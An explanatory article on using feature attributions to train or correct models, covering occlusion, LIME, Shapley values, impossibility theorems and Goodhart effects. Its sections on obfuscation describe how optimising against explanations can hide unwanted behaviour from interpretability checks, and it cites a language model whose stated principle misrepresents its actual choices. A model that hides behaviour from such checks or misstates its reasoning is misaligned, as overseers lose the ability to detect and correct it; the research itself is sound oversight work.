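# Optimising black-box models with interpretability signals, and what happens when explanations become targets

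## What it means to optimise a model with its explanations

A machine-learning model maps an input, such as a photograph or a written question, to an output, such as a probability or a paragraph of text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output for each input. Nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at its weights, so researchers have built many methods for explaining outputs. Most people who use these explanations only read them, as when a doctor checks whether a diagnosis rests on the right symptoms or a developer looks for a bug.

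In a smaller line of work, engineers use explanations to improve the system, whether by picking new training examples, rewriting a prompt, calculating a reward or adjusting the weights. They hope that a model with better explanations will also be a better model. Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues reviewed the early methods in *Beyond Explaining* (2022) and ran their own experiments. They found that the benefits can be significant, even for properties that are hard to quantify, but that success depends on the model, the data and the explanation method.

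### Black boxes and post hoc explanations

A black-box model is one that an investigator can only query for outputs, without access to its weights or its internal activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer. The term describes the investigator's access more than the model itself. A commercial language model, for example, is a black box to customers but not to the company that trained it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call full access white-box and describe many levels in between, such as access to the probabilities with which a language model picks its next word.

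An explanation is post hoc when a separate procedure produces it after training. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast this with models such as small decision trees, whose structure is itself the explanation. A post hoc method doesn't change the original model or its accuracy, but the explanation it produces is an approximation. Some post hoc methods are also model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

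Writers often confuse these terms, but the difference matters here. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, adds up the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each input value changes) along a path between two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers of a network. Both methods are post hoc, but they need access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send queries can't use them.

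All the methods named so far produce feature attributions, which score each part of an input, like a word or an image patch, by how much it contributed to one output. A contribution is only meaningful relative to some alternative, so these methods need a baseline to compare the input with, such as a blank image, a sentence with words masked out, or an average customer.

### Three ways to compute an attribution

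Occlusion is the simplest. Replace one feature with its baseline value, query the model again, and record how far the output falls. If $x$ is the input, $x'$ the baseline and $x_{-i}$ the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value, the score of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

Even the choice of baseline is tricky. Du and colleagues give the example of covering part of a photograph with a green patch, which removes what was there but may also add evidence for "grass".

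Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME treats each word or image patch as a switch. It turns random sets of switches off, queries the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. Writing $z$ for a setting of the switches and $f(z)$ for the model's output on the matching input, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

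$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, which shrinks with distance from the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for instance by capping its number of words. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a model with $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their real values and all the others sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

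$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what feature $i$ adds.

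Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. They proved that, among methods whose explanation is a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the starting value must add up to the output being explained (local accuracy). A missing feature must get a score of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not go down (consistency). They also found the weights $\pi_x(z)$ that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and generally do not produce Shapley values.

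Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all $2^d$ combinations of $d$ features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, and with more features, people estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### A worked example

Take a toy spam filter that looks for two words. Let $a = 1$ if the first word is present and $b = 1$ if the second is, and let the spam score be

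$$f = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.4ab.$$

The last term is an interaction, because the two words together are more suspicious than their separate effects combined. The four possible outputs are $f(0,0) = 0.2$, $f(1,0) = 0.5$, $f(0,1) = 0.3$ and $f(1,1) = 1.0$. An email arrives with both words, and the baseline is an email with neither.

Occlusion removes one word at a time. Removing $a$ lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.3, so $a$ gets 0.7. Removing $b$ lowers it to 0.5, so $b$ gets 0.5. These add up to 1.2, although the output rose by only 0.8 over the baseline. The surplus of 0.4 is the interaction between the two words, which occlusion counts twice because removing either word eliminates it.

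Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. Word $a$ adds $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ if it comes first and $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$ if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. For $b$ the two figures are 0.1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.3. The scores now sum to 0.8, the actual change in output, because each word receives half of the interaction.

LIME's attributions depend on its weights. Suppose the full email has weight 1, an email with one word removed has weight ½, and the empty email has weight ¼. With no length penalty, the best-fitting line has coefficients of about 0.57 for $a$ and 0.37 for $b$, and it predicts 0.96 for the full email, which the filter scored at 1.0.

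These answers are all arithmetically correct. They differ because they answer different questions, and changing the baseline changes the question again. If the baseline is an email that contains $a$ but not $b$, the Shapley values become 0 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, because only $b$ differs between the two emails. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a product of two features, and conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions.

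Features that occur together create another difficulty. If the two words always appear in the same emails, the data contains no emails with only one of them, yet occlusion and Shapley values both depend on the filter's output for such emails. This makes the explanation less reliable as a description of the filter, and it may be even less reliable as a target, because changing the outputs on emails that never arrive can alter the explanation without affecting the filter's everyday performance.

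### The loop, and where the change goes in

To optimise a model with its explanations, someone queries the model, computes an explanation, compares it with what they want, changes something, and repeats the process. They may make the comparison by judgement or with a formula.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of the whole loop with a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME explanations showed part of the reason, which was that the classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then showed LIME explanations to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, asked them which words to delete, retrained the classifier without those words, and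 repeated this for three rounds. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and each finished classifier took about eleven minutes of work.

The workers did not know the web pages existed, so the pages remained a held-out test. A version of the classifier that the researchers had cleaned by hand scored 69.0% on the web pages, well above the original, but 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, below the original. Choosing between the two by their accuracy on the newsgroup posts would therefore have picked the wrong model.

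Deleting words is one of several possible changes. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) sort methods by whether they change the data, add a term to the training objective, change the parameters directly, or correct the outputs afterwards. *IMPACTX* (2025), a paper on training image classifiers with explanations, repeats a different division, into changes to the data, the intermediate features, the loss and the gradient. For language models, prompts and rewards can also be changed.

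| Where the change goes in | What someone does | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds, removes or relabels examples and retrains | The ability to train the model, but no view of its inside |
| Prompt or decoding | Rewords the prompt, or steers the choice of words as the model writes | Queries for the prompt; usually word probabilities for decoding |
| Reward | Scores answers partly by their attributions and trains on the scores | The ability to train the model; the attributions may come from queries |
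| Weights | Penalises unwanted attributions during training, or rescales gradients or activations | Gradients, activations or both |

The data route turns a desired explanation into an ordinary training example. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, start from the occlusion formula. If an expert knows the right output $y$ for an input and thinks feature $i$ should have the score $R_i^*$, then the model's output with that feature at baseline should be $y - R_i^*$. So they add the altered input to the training set with that value as its label. In the spam example, an owner who accepts the score of 1.0 but thinks $a$ should contribute nothing would add the email $(0,1)$ with the label 1.0. The method treats the model as a black box, except that someone must be able to retrain it.

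Changing the weights is more direct. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives the general objective as the sum of the usual penalty for wrong predictions, a penalty for explanations that differ from a human-approved one, and a term that keeps explanations simple. This makes the explanation an explicit target. Minimising the sum by the standard method involves computing how the explanation changes with every weight, which requires white-box access.

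With language models, the prompt is the easiest place to intervene. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests using attributions to find the words in a prompt that drive a wrong answer, then rewriting them. It also proposes using attributions in training, so that the words responsible for a failure count for more than the rest of the answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did train on attributions, by applying direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, to pairs ranked by attribution. The features behind the model's explanations moved closer to those behind its answers, and task accuracy did not fall.

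Computing the explanation requires its own access to the model, separate from the access needed to make the change. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only queries, but each query has to return a number, and many commercial language models return only text. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, a method that reads word probabilities is grey-box rather than black-box. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses only text. It trains a substitute model on a language model's prompts and responses to score how well sentences from the two fit together, then uses the substitute to train a small network that picks out the influential sentences of a prompt. Optimising against those scores would mean optimising against the substitute, including any errors it has.

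### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier papers often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

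A useful explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how the model works either. A hypothetical system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced those answers.

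*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies the explanations that language models write about their own answers. In one example, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle is reasonable, but it wrongly predicts that the model would drive straight on in the second case too.

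That paper is on the whole favourable to such explanations. Its test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and it reports the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observer models. People may not catch such cases without help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which readers often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

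Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and researchers have to estimate it indirectly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they already knew, and it recovered over 90% of them. Researchers don't have such a list of important features for a large network, so they rely on substitute tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

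Attribution methods that rely only on queries also cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same output for every input. Both networks will get the same occlusion scores and Shapley values, however differently they work inside. Such a method can faithfully describe how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, but it cannot show whether the model reached an output honestly or by another route that gives the same result.

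### When the explanation becomes the target

Goodhart's law, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching to the exam. An explanation score is a proxy for the desired behaviour, and an optimiser can improve the explanation without improving the behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour persists but the explanation no longer shows it, the outcome is called obfuscation.

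For example, suppose the spam filter's owner trains it until the occlusion score of $a$ is zero for emails with both words, hoping that it will stop using $a$. Training can achieve this score by raising $f(0,1)$ from 0.3 to 1.0 and leaving the other three outputs unchanged. The score is then $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$, but the filter still uses $a$, since it gives 0.5 to an email containing only $a$ and 0.2 to an empty one.

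The same can happen with Shapley values. If $a$ adds 0.3 when $b$ is absent and subtracts 0.3 when $b$ is present, its Shapley value is zero, even though it changes the output every time. In both cases, several solutions satisfy the target, and training may settle on any of them without any intention to deceive.

How much a corrected explanation constrains a model depends on the model. Michiels and colleagues show that in a linear model, one corrected example fixes the weight of the corresponding feature, because a linear feature has the same effect everywhere. In the toy filter, the interaction term lets a feature's effect vary between examples, so correcting one example doesn't settle the others. Modern networks contain a great many such interactions. The impossibility theorems for attributions generalise this point.

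Optimising a proxy does not always harm the true goal, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a proxy that differs from the true goal by some error. When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting for a high proxy score keeps improving results on the true goal. As extreme errors become more common, selection stops helping and eventually makes those results worse. People have to find out which case applies to a given explanation method on a given model, and the kinds of evidence they have differ considerably in what they can establish.

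A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, so it can permanently rule out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice. Controlled experiments are better for that, because researchers can plant a flaw in a model, correct the explanation, and then check whether the flaw has gone. However, the models are usually small, and a planted flaw may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself. Records from production training are more realistic, but they come from the companies that did the training, which decide what to publish and rarely train a second copy of the model for comparison. Claims about systems that nobody has built yet can rest only on argument. Much of the case for a rule against training on interpretability tools is of this kind, and it is as strong as its premises about what future models will be able to do.

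## Theorems on what an attribution can tell an optimiser

Suppose a bank trains a credit model until income has a positive attribution. The bank presumably wants the model to give an applicant a higher score when their income goes up, but a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that for the most widely used attribution methods.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every method that has two properties. Completeness is another name for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy. The scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline $\mu$, which can be a single input or a whole distribution such as the training data:

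$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear and complete. Completeness is useful for some purposes, such as letting Shapley values divide up a reward without changing which behaviour earns the most, but not for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input.

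### Two models with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show the problem. Take the models

$$f_1(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(x) = 3x - 2x^2,$$

with baseline 0 and input 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Integrated Gradients arrives at this by averaging the slope between 0 and 1. The slope of $f_1$ is 1 all the way. The slope of $f_2$ starts at 3 and ends at −1, which also averages 1.

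However, $f_1$ is rising at the input and $f_2$ is falling. If $x$ goes up to 1.1, $f_1$ gives 1.1 and $f_2$ gives 0.88. If $x$ were income, the second model would give an applicant a lower score after a pay rise, and a bank that trained for a positive attribution would have no reason to prefer the first model. Occlusion also gives 1 to both models because, although it isn't complete in general, it computes the same difference when there is only one feature.

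### The general result

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a statistical test. Someone who sees only the attribution must decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with the feature near $x$ (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis assumed true.

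A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Always rejecting the null hypothesis gives 0 and 1. Any way of guessing without looking at the model gives two numbers that add up to 1, and the theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The proof generalises the example. It takes any model behaviour in a small interval around the input, and any number $\phi$. It then bends the function outside the interval, where part of the baseline lies, until the average baseline output is exactly $\phi$ below the output at the input. Completeness makes the attribution equal to $\phi$, and linearity extends the construction to models with many features. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every local behaviour, so an optimiser that hits its target attribution exactly may still end up with any behaviour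 near the input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the input and the baseline includes some values outside the interval in question. Features like income or pixel brightness suit this assumption. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet it. The proof is for continuous features, and the researchers expect it to extend to discrete ones that take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent takes only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover attributions that work by deleting words from a prompt, although the toy spam filter shows that similar failures happen there.

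### The worst case and the typical case

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case figures, so a single pair of misleading models is enough to prove the theorem. Someone who applies SHAP to ordinarily trained networks could still do much better than chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They took models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. For suitable baselines, the signs differ more than a quarter of the time. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

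They then tested real networks. On each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, they trained ten networks with different random seeds. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. From these outputs they determined whether raising the feature raises the output on average, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. Finally, they checked how well each attribution method predicted these results, using 40 different cut-offs.

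SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple functions. The image tests are weaker evidence about how people use attributions, because they treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually want to know about whole regions.

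Optimising for an attribution makes the worst case more relevant. Ordinary training has no particular tendency to produce models with misleading attributions, but training that rewards the attribution favours any model with the right score, even if its attributions mislead.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model for the answer. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. Then someone can query the model at $n$ random points in the range and raise the alarm if any output has moved too far. This test gives no false alarms, and its sensitivity is

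$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, the researchers estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds when the model's steepness is limited in this way.

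The answers to such queries can also serve as the training target. The owner of the spam filter could penalise any change in output when a word is removed, over many emails, including emails that contain only that word. This penalty is closer to what the owner wants than a Shapley value of zero on one email. The owner still needs to run new queries after training, because a flexible model can behave well on the emails checked during training and differently on emails that fall between them.

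### Assumptions that make attributions informative

The impossibility theorem has exceptions. For a linear model, all the common methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may give the wrong one, because they also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline. Most other exceptions come from knowing in advance that the model is simple.

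Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out how simple a class of models has to be for several methods to give informative explanations. They start with all the models in the class that give the observed output for an input, then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are more restricted than the first group in what they can predict on some sample of other inputs.

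SHAP is uninformative by this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP value depends on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled point in its own tiny box, away from all the points that matter for SHAP, and predict anything there without changing the explanation. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ boxes, so it can't isolate every point in a large enough sample, and SHAP becomes informative. Gradients are likewise uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when the slope is bounded, but become informative when the slope's rate of change is also bounded.

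Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. If the class of models is rich enough, correcting a model's explanations on, say, a thousand training examples doesn't by itself establish anything about its predictions on other inputs. However, the proof covers only tabular data and concerns only what someone can rule out with certainty. The researchers still consider explanations a useful heuristic for tasks such as debugging.

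*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves a more encouraging theorem for people who want a model to stop using a feature altogether. It first shows that a SHAP value of zero at every data point is not enough to establish that the model ignores a feature. In the paper's counterexample, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, but SHAP also uses the function's values off the ring, and these cancel out the feature's attribution at every point on the ring.

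They then proved that the guarantee does hold over the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take individually. A feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these points exactly when the model ignores the feature there, and a small average value means that removing the feature has little effect. People can sample such points by shuffling each column of the data table separately. This would show that word $a$ matters in the spam filter where its two effects cancel out. Its Shapley value is zero for an email with both words but 0.3 for an email with only $a$, and the shuffled data would include emails with only $a$.

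The theorem holds for models of any complexity, so it also applies to a model trained to have small SHAP values. The average over shuffled data is therefore a safer target than the values for a few chosen inputs. But the guarantee is for the whole shuffled distribution, and a model trained on a fixed set of shuffled rows could learn to have small SHAP values only on those rows. The final check therefore needs a new shuffle.

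Correlated features also make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect the individual model, survive retraining and put every feature in order. Rankings changed with the random seed in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced the reversals to below 1%, but required treating some features as tied. Without this averaging, the random seed may determine which features an engineer removes by repeatedly deleting the top-ranked one and retraining.

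### Selecting on a proxy that contains errors

In another common setup, someone scores many candidates, such as models, prompts or answers, and keeps the best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error, which they assume is independent of the goal. If the error's standard deviation is $\varepsilon$ times the goal's, the correlation between score and goal across all candidates is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. A small error therefore means a high correlation. Among the top scorers the correlation can be quite different, and it depends on how common extreme errors are.

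To see why, suppose only candidates with a score of at least $m$ survive. A candidate with goal value $g$ then needs an error of at least $m - g$ to survive. The correlation among the survivors depends on how far survivors with goal value $g$ exceed the threshold on average.

Normally distributed errors have thin tails, so large errors are very rare. The larger the error a candidate needs to pass the cutoff, the less it typically overshoots. Better candidates need less error, so they overshoot more, and a higher score still indicates a better candidate. The correlation between score and goal weakens as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it remains useful as long as the selected share is above roughly $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. If the error is a fifth as variable as the goal ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), that share is about four candidates in a million.

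If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average overshoot is the same for everyone. If the goal also has a maximum, the correlation among top scorers is zero, and stricter selection neither helps nor hurts.

With a heavy-tailed error, such as one whose probability density falls off as the power $x^{-\beta}$, the overshoot grows with the error required. The average score of a surviving candidate is

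$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge m,\, G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2},$$

which goes down as $g$ goes up. Suppose the goal ranges from 0 to 1, the threshold is 10 and $\beta$ is 4. The worst survivors then have an average score of 15 and the best have 14.5. The correlation has reversed, because the highest scores now belong to the candidates with the largest errors.

This reversal can happen even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when errors are heavy-tailed and the goal has a maximum, an overall correlation of 0.99 may justify selecting the top 14% but no smaller fraction. When the goal is also heavy-tailed, the reversal may come only under much stricter selection, or not at all.

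A reversed correlation also doesn't mean that selection does worse than no selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, the average goal value of the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates as selection gets stricter, which is the same result as no selection. If the error has a thin enough tail and the goal has no maximum, the average grows without limit.

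### Errors that depend on the goal

Results can be much worse when the error is not independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet strict selection makes the goal infinitely bad. Extreme errors are most common among the worst candidates, so those candidates get the extreme scores.

Strict selection can also fail when the error has thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with a goal value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed error with mean zero, and the other candidates have no error. Strict selection still removes the whole gain, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error than from an exceptional candidate.

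In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the dependence between goal and error more systematically. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal whatever the correlation. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where low goal values go with large errors, selection drives the goal to its minimum.

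Some evidence suggests that dependence between error and goal matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers to provide its training signal, and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. Optimising such scores should keep helping if the errors are independent of the goal, but earlier experiments by other researchers found that it eventually hurts. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation.

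Explanation scores have the same problem. Suppose an engineer wants a spam filter that ignores word $a$, and selects filters in which the word has a small Shapley value on a given email. A filter that ignores the word correctly gets a value of exactly zero, but a filter that uses the word can also get zero if the word's effects cancel out. The errors therefore favour only filters that use the word, so it is a poor assumption that error is independent of whether a filter uses it.

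Such a score also has a maximum, as does, for example, the overlap between a model's attributions and a person's highlights. Tails matter less in that case. Once many candidates have a perfect score, the score can't separate them, and the outcome depends on what share of them behave well. Gradient descent adds a complication because it doesn't choose from a fixed pool and can reach models that a random sample would almost never contain.

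One possible response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports this with a proof about agents that pursue a fixed proxy. Under its conditions, a highly capable agent produces a catastrophic outcome unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the goal, whereas an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces good results. However, an engineer needs a separate measurement of the goal to know when to stop optimising an explanation score.

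El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest combining several measures whose errors are independent, since it is harder to exploit all of them at once. Adding Integrated Gradients to SHAP would not achieve this, because the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct in their proof receive the same misleading score from every complete and linear method, including these two. Direct queries near the input are a better complement, because they measure the behaviour that those attributions can miss.

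## Controlled experiments that correct classifiers through their explanations

In most experiments, correcting the explanations of a classifier trained on flawed data raises its accuracy on data without the flaw. It is harder to establish that accuracy rises because the classifier now uses the right features. In one set of experiments on questions about photographs, deliberately wrong corrections worked as well as right ones.

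### Counterexamples

The simplest model-agnostic method is CAIPI, which Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting introduced in 2019. It builds on active learning, in which a model selects unlabelled examples that it finds difficult and a person labels them. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
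2. Select an unlabelled example, predict its label and explain the prediction, for instance with LIME.
3. Show all three to a person, who corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant features, the person marks those features.
4. For each marked feature, make one or more copies of the example in which that feature has a different value and the label stays the same.
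5. Add the example and its copies to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The copies are counterexamples. In the spam example, the copy is the email without $a$, still labelled as spam. A filter that depends on $a$ will tend to misclassify the copy, so training pushes it towards other features. The new value of a marked feature can be a random value, a fixed alternative, or a value from another training example of the same class.

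Schramowski and colleagues tested counterexamples on fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a 4 × 4 patch in a random corner of every picture. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the class, so a network could classify them from the patch alone, but in the test pictures the shade was random. Without corrections, the network scored 97% on the training pictures and 48% on the test pictures. One counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, but five brought no further gain. Training accuracy fell to between 92% and 93%, which makes sense if the network had stopped relying on the patch.

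However, a program acted as the annotator and marked the patch correctly every time. Because every training picture was corrected, the experiment amounts to randomising a known patch throughout the data, which anyone who knew about the patch could have done without an explanation. The result shows that this kind of correction works once someone has found the flaw, but it gives much less evidence about whether explanations help people find it.

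### Setting an attribution to any value

CAIPI can only teach a model that a feature doesn't matter. The method of Michiels and colleagues can set a feature's occlusion score to any value $R_i^*$, because it gives the copy with that feature at its baseline the target $y - R_i^*$ instead of $y$.

Suppose the true relationship is $y = 2a + 0.5b$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. An expert looks at the input $(1,1)$, for which the right output is 2.5. Feature $b$ should contribute 0.5, so the method adds the input $(1,0)$ with the target $2.5 - 0.5 = 2.0$. A linear model with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ and constant $w_0$ that fits both examples must satisfy

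$$w_a + w_b + w_0 = 2.5 \quad\text{and}\quad w_a + w_0 = 2.0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w_b = 0.5$, which is correct whatever the weight was before.

Now suppose the expert marks $b$ as irrelevant because it contributes less than $a$. CAIPI adds $(1,0)$ with the unchanged target 2.5, and the same subtraction gives $w_b = 0$. The model still gets $(1,1)$ right, because $a$ or the constant makes up the difference, but becomes wrong for inputs without $b$. The two methods add the same example only if the desired score is zero.

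Shapley values are harder to impose. An input with $d$ features has $2^d$ combinations of real and baseline values, but the desired Shapley values and the target output provide only $d+1$ equations. Michiels and colleagues assign outputs to the combinations by assuming that each feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present. This produces wrong training labels when features interact.

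In the toy spam filter, the output for an email with both words is 1.0, and the correct Shapley values are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$. With these values, the method would label the email with only $a$ as $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$, although the correct output is 0.5, and the email with only $b$ as 0.5 instead of 0.3. The occlusion scores, 0.7 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, give the correct label in both cases. Occlusion is therefore the better training signal here, even though it counts the interaction twice. In the experiments with logistic regression and with house prices, correcting Shapley values also helped less than correcting occlusion scores.

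Michiels and colleagues first tried to recover linear models with five features, starting from weights of zero. With their method, one fully explained example brought the error on held-out data to zero. CAIPI's error grew without limit, but the comparison was harsh because the researchers had CAIPI treat the least important feature of every example as irrelevant when it was not. In the logistic regression test, they marked features as irrelevant only if their occlusion score was zero, and CAIPI still did worse than their method.

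Nobody knows the correct model for Boston house prices, so the researchers trained an ensemble of ten decision trees on the whole dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and used its explanations to teach an untrained ensemble of the same design. Their method used the examples more than twice as efficiently as CAIPI, which did worse than training without explanations.

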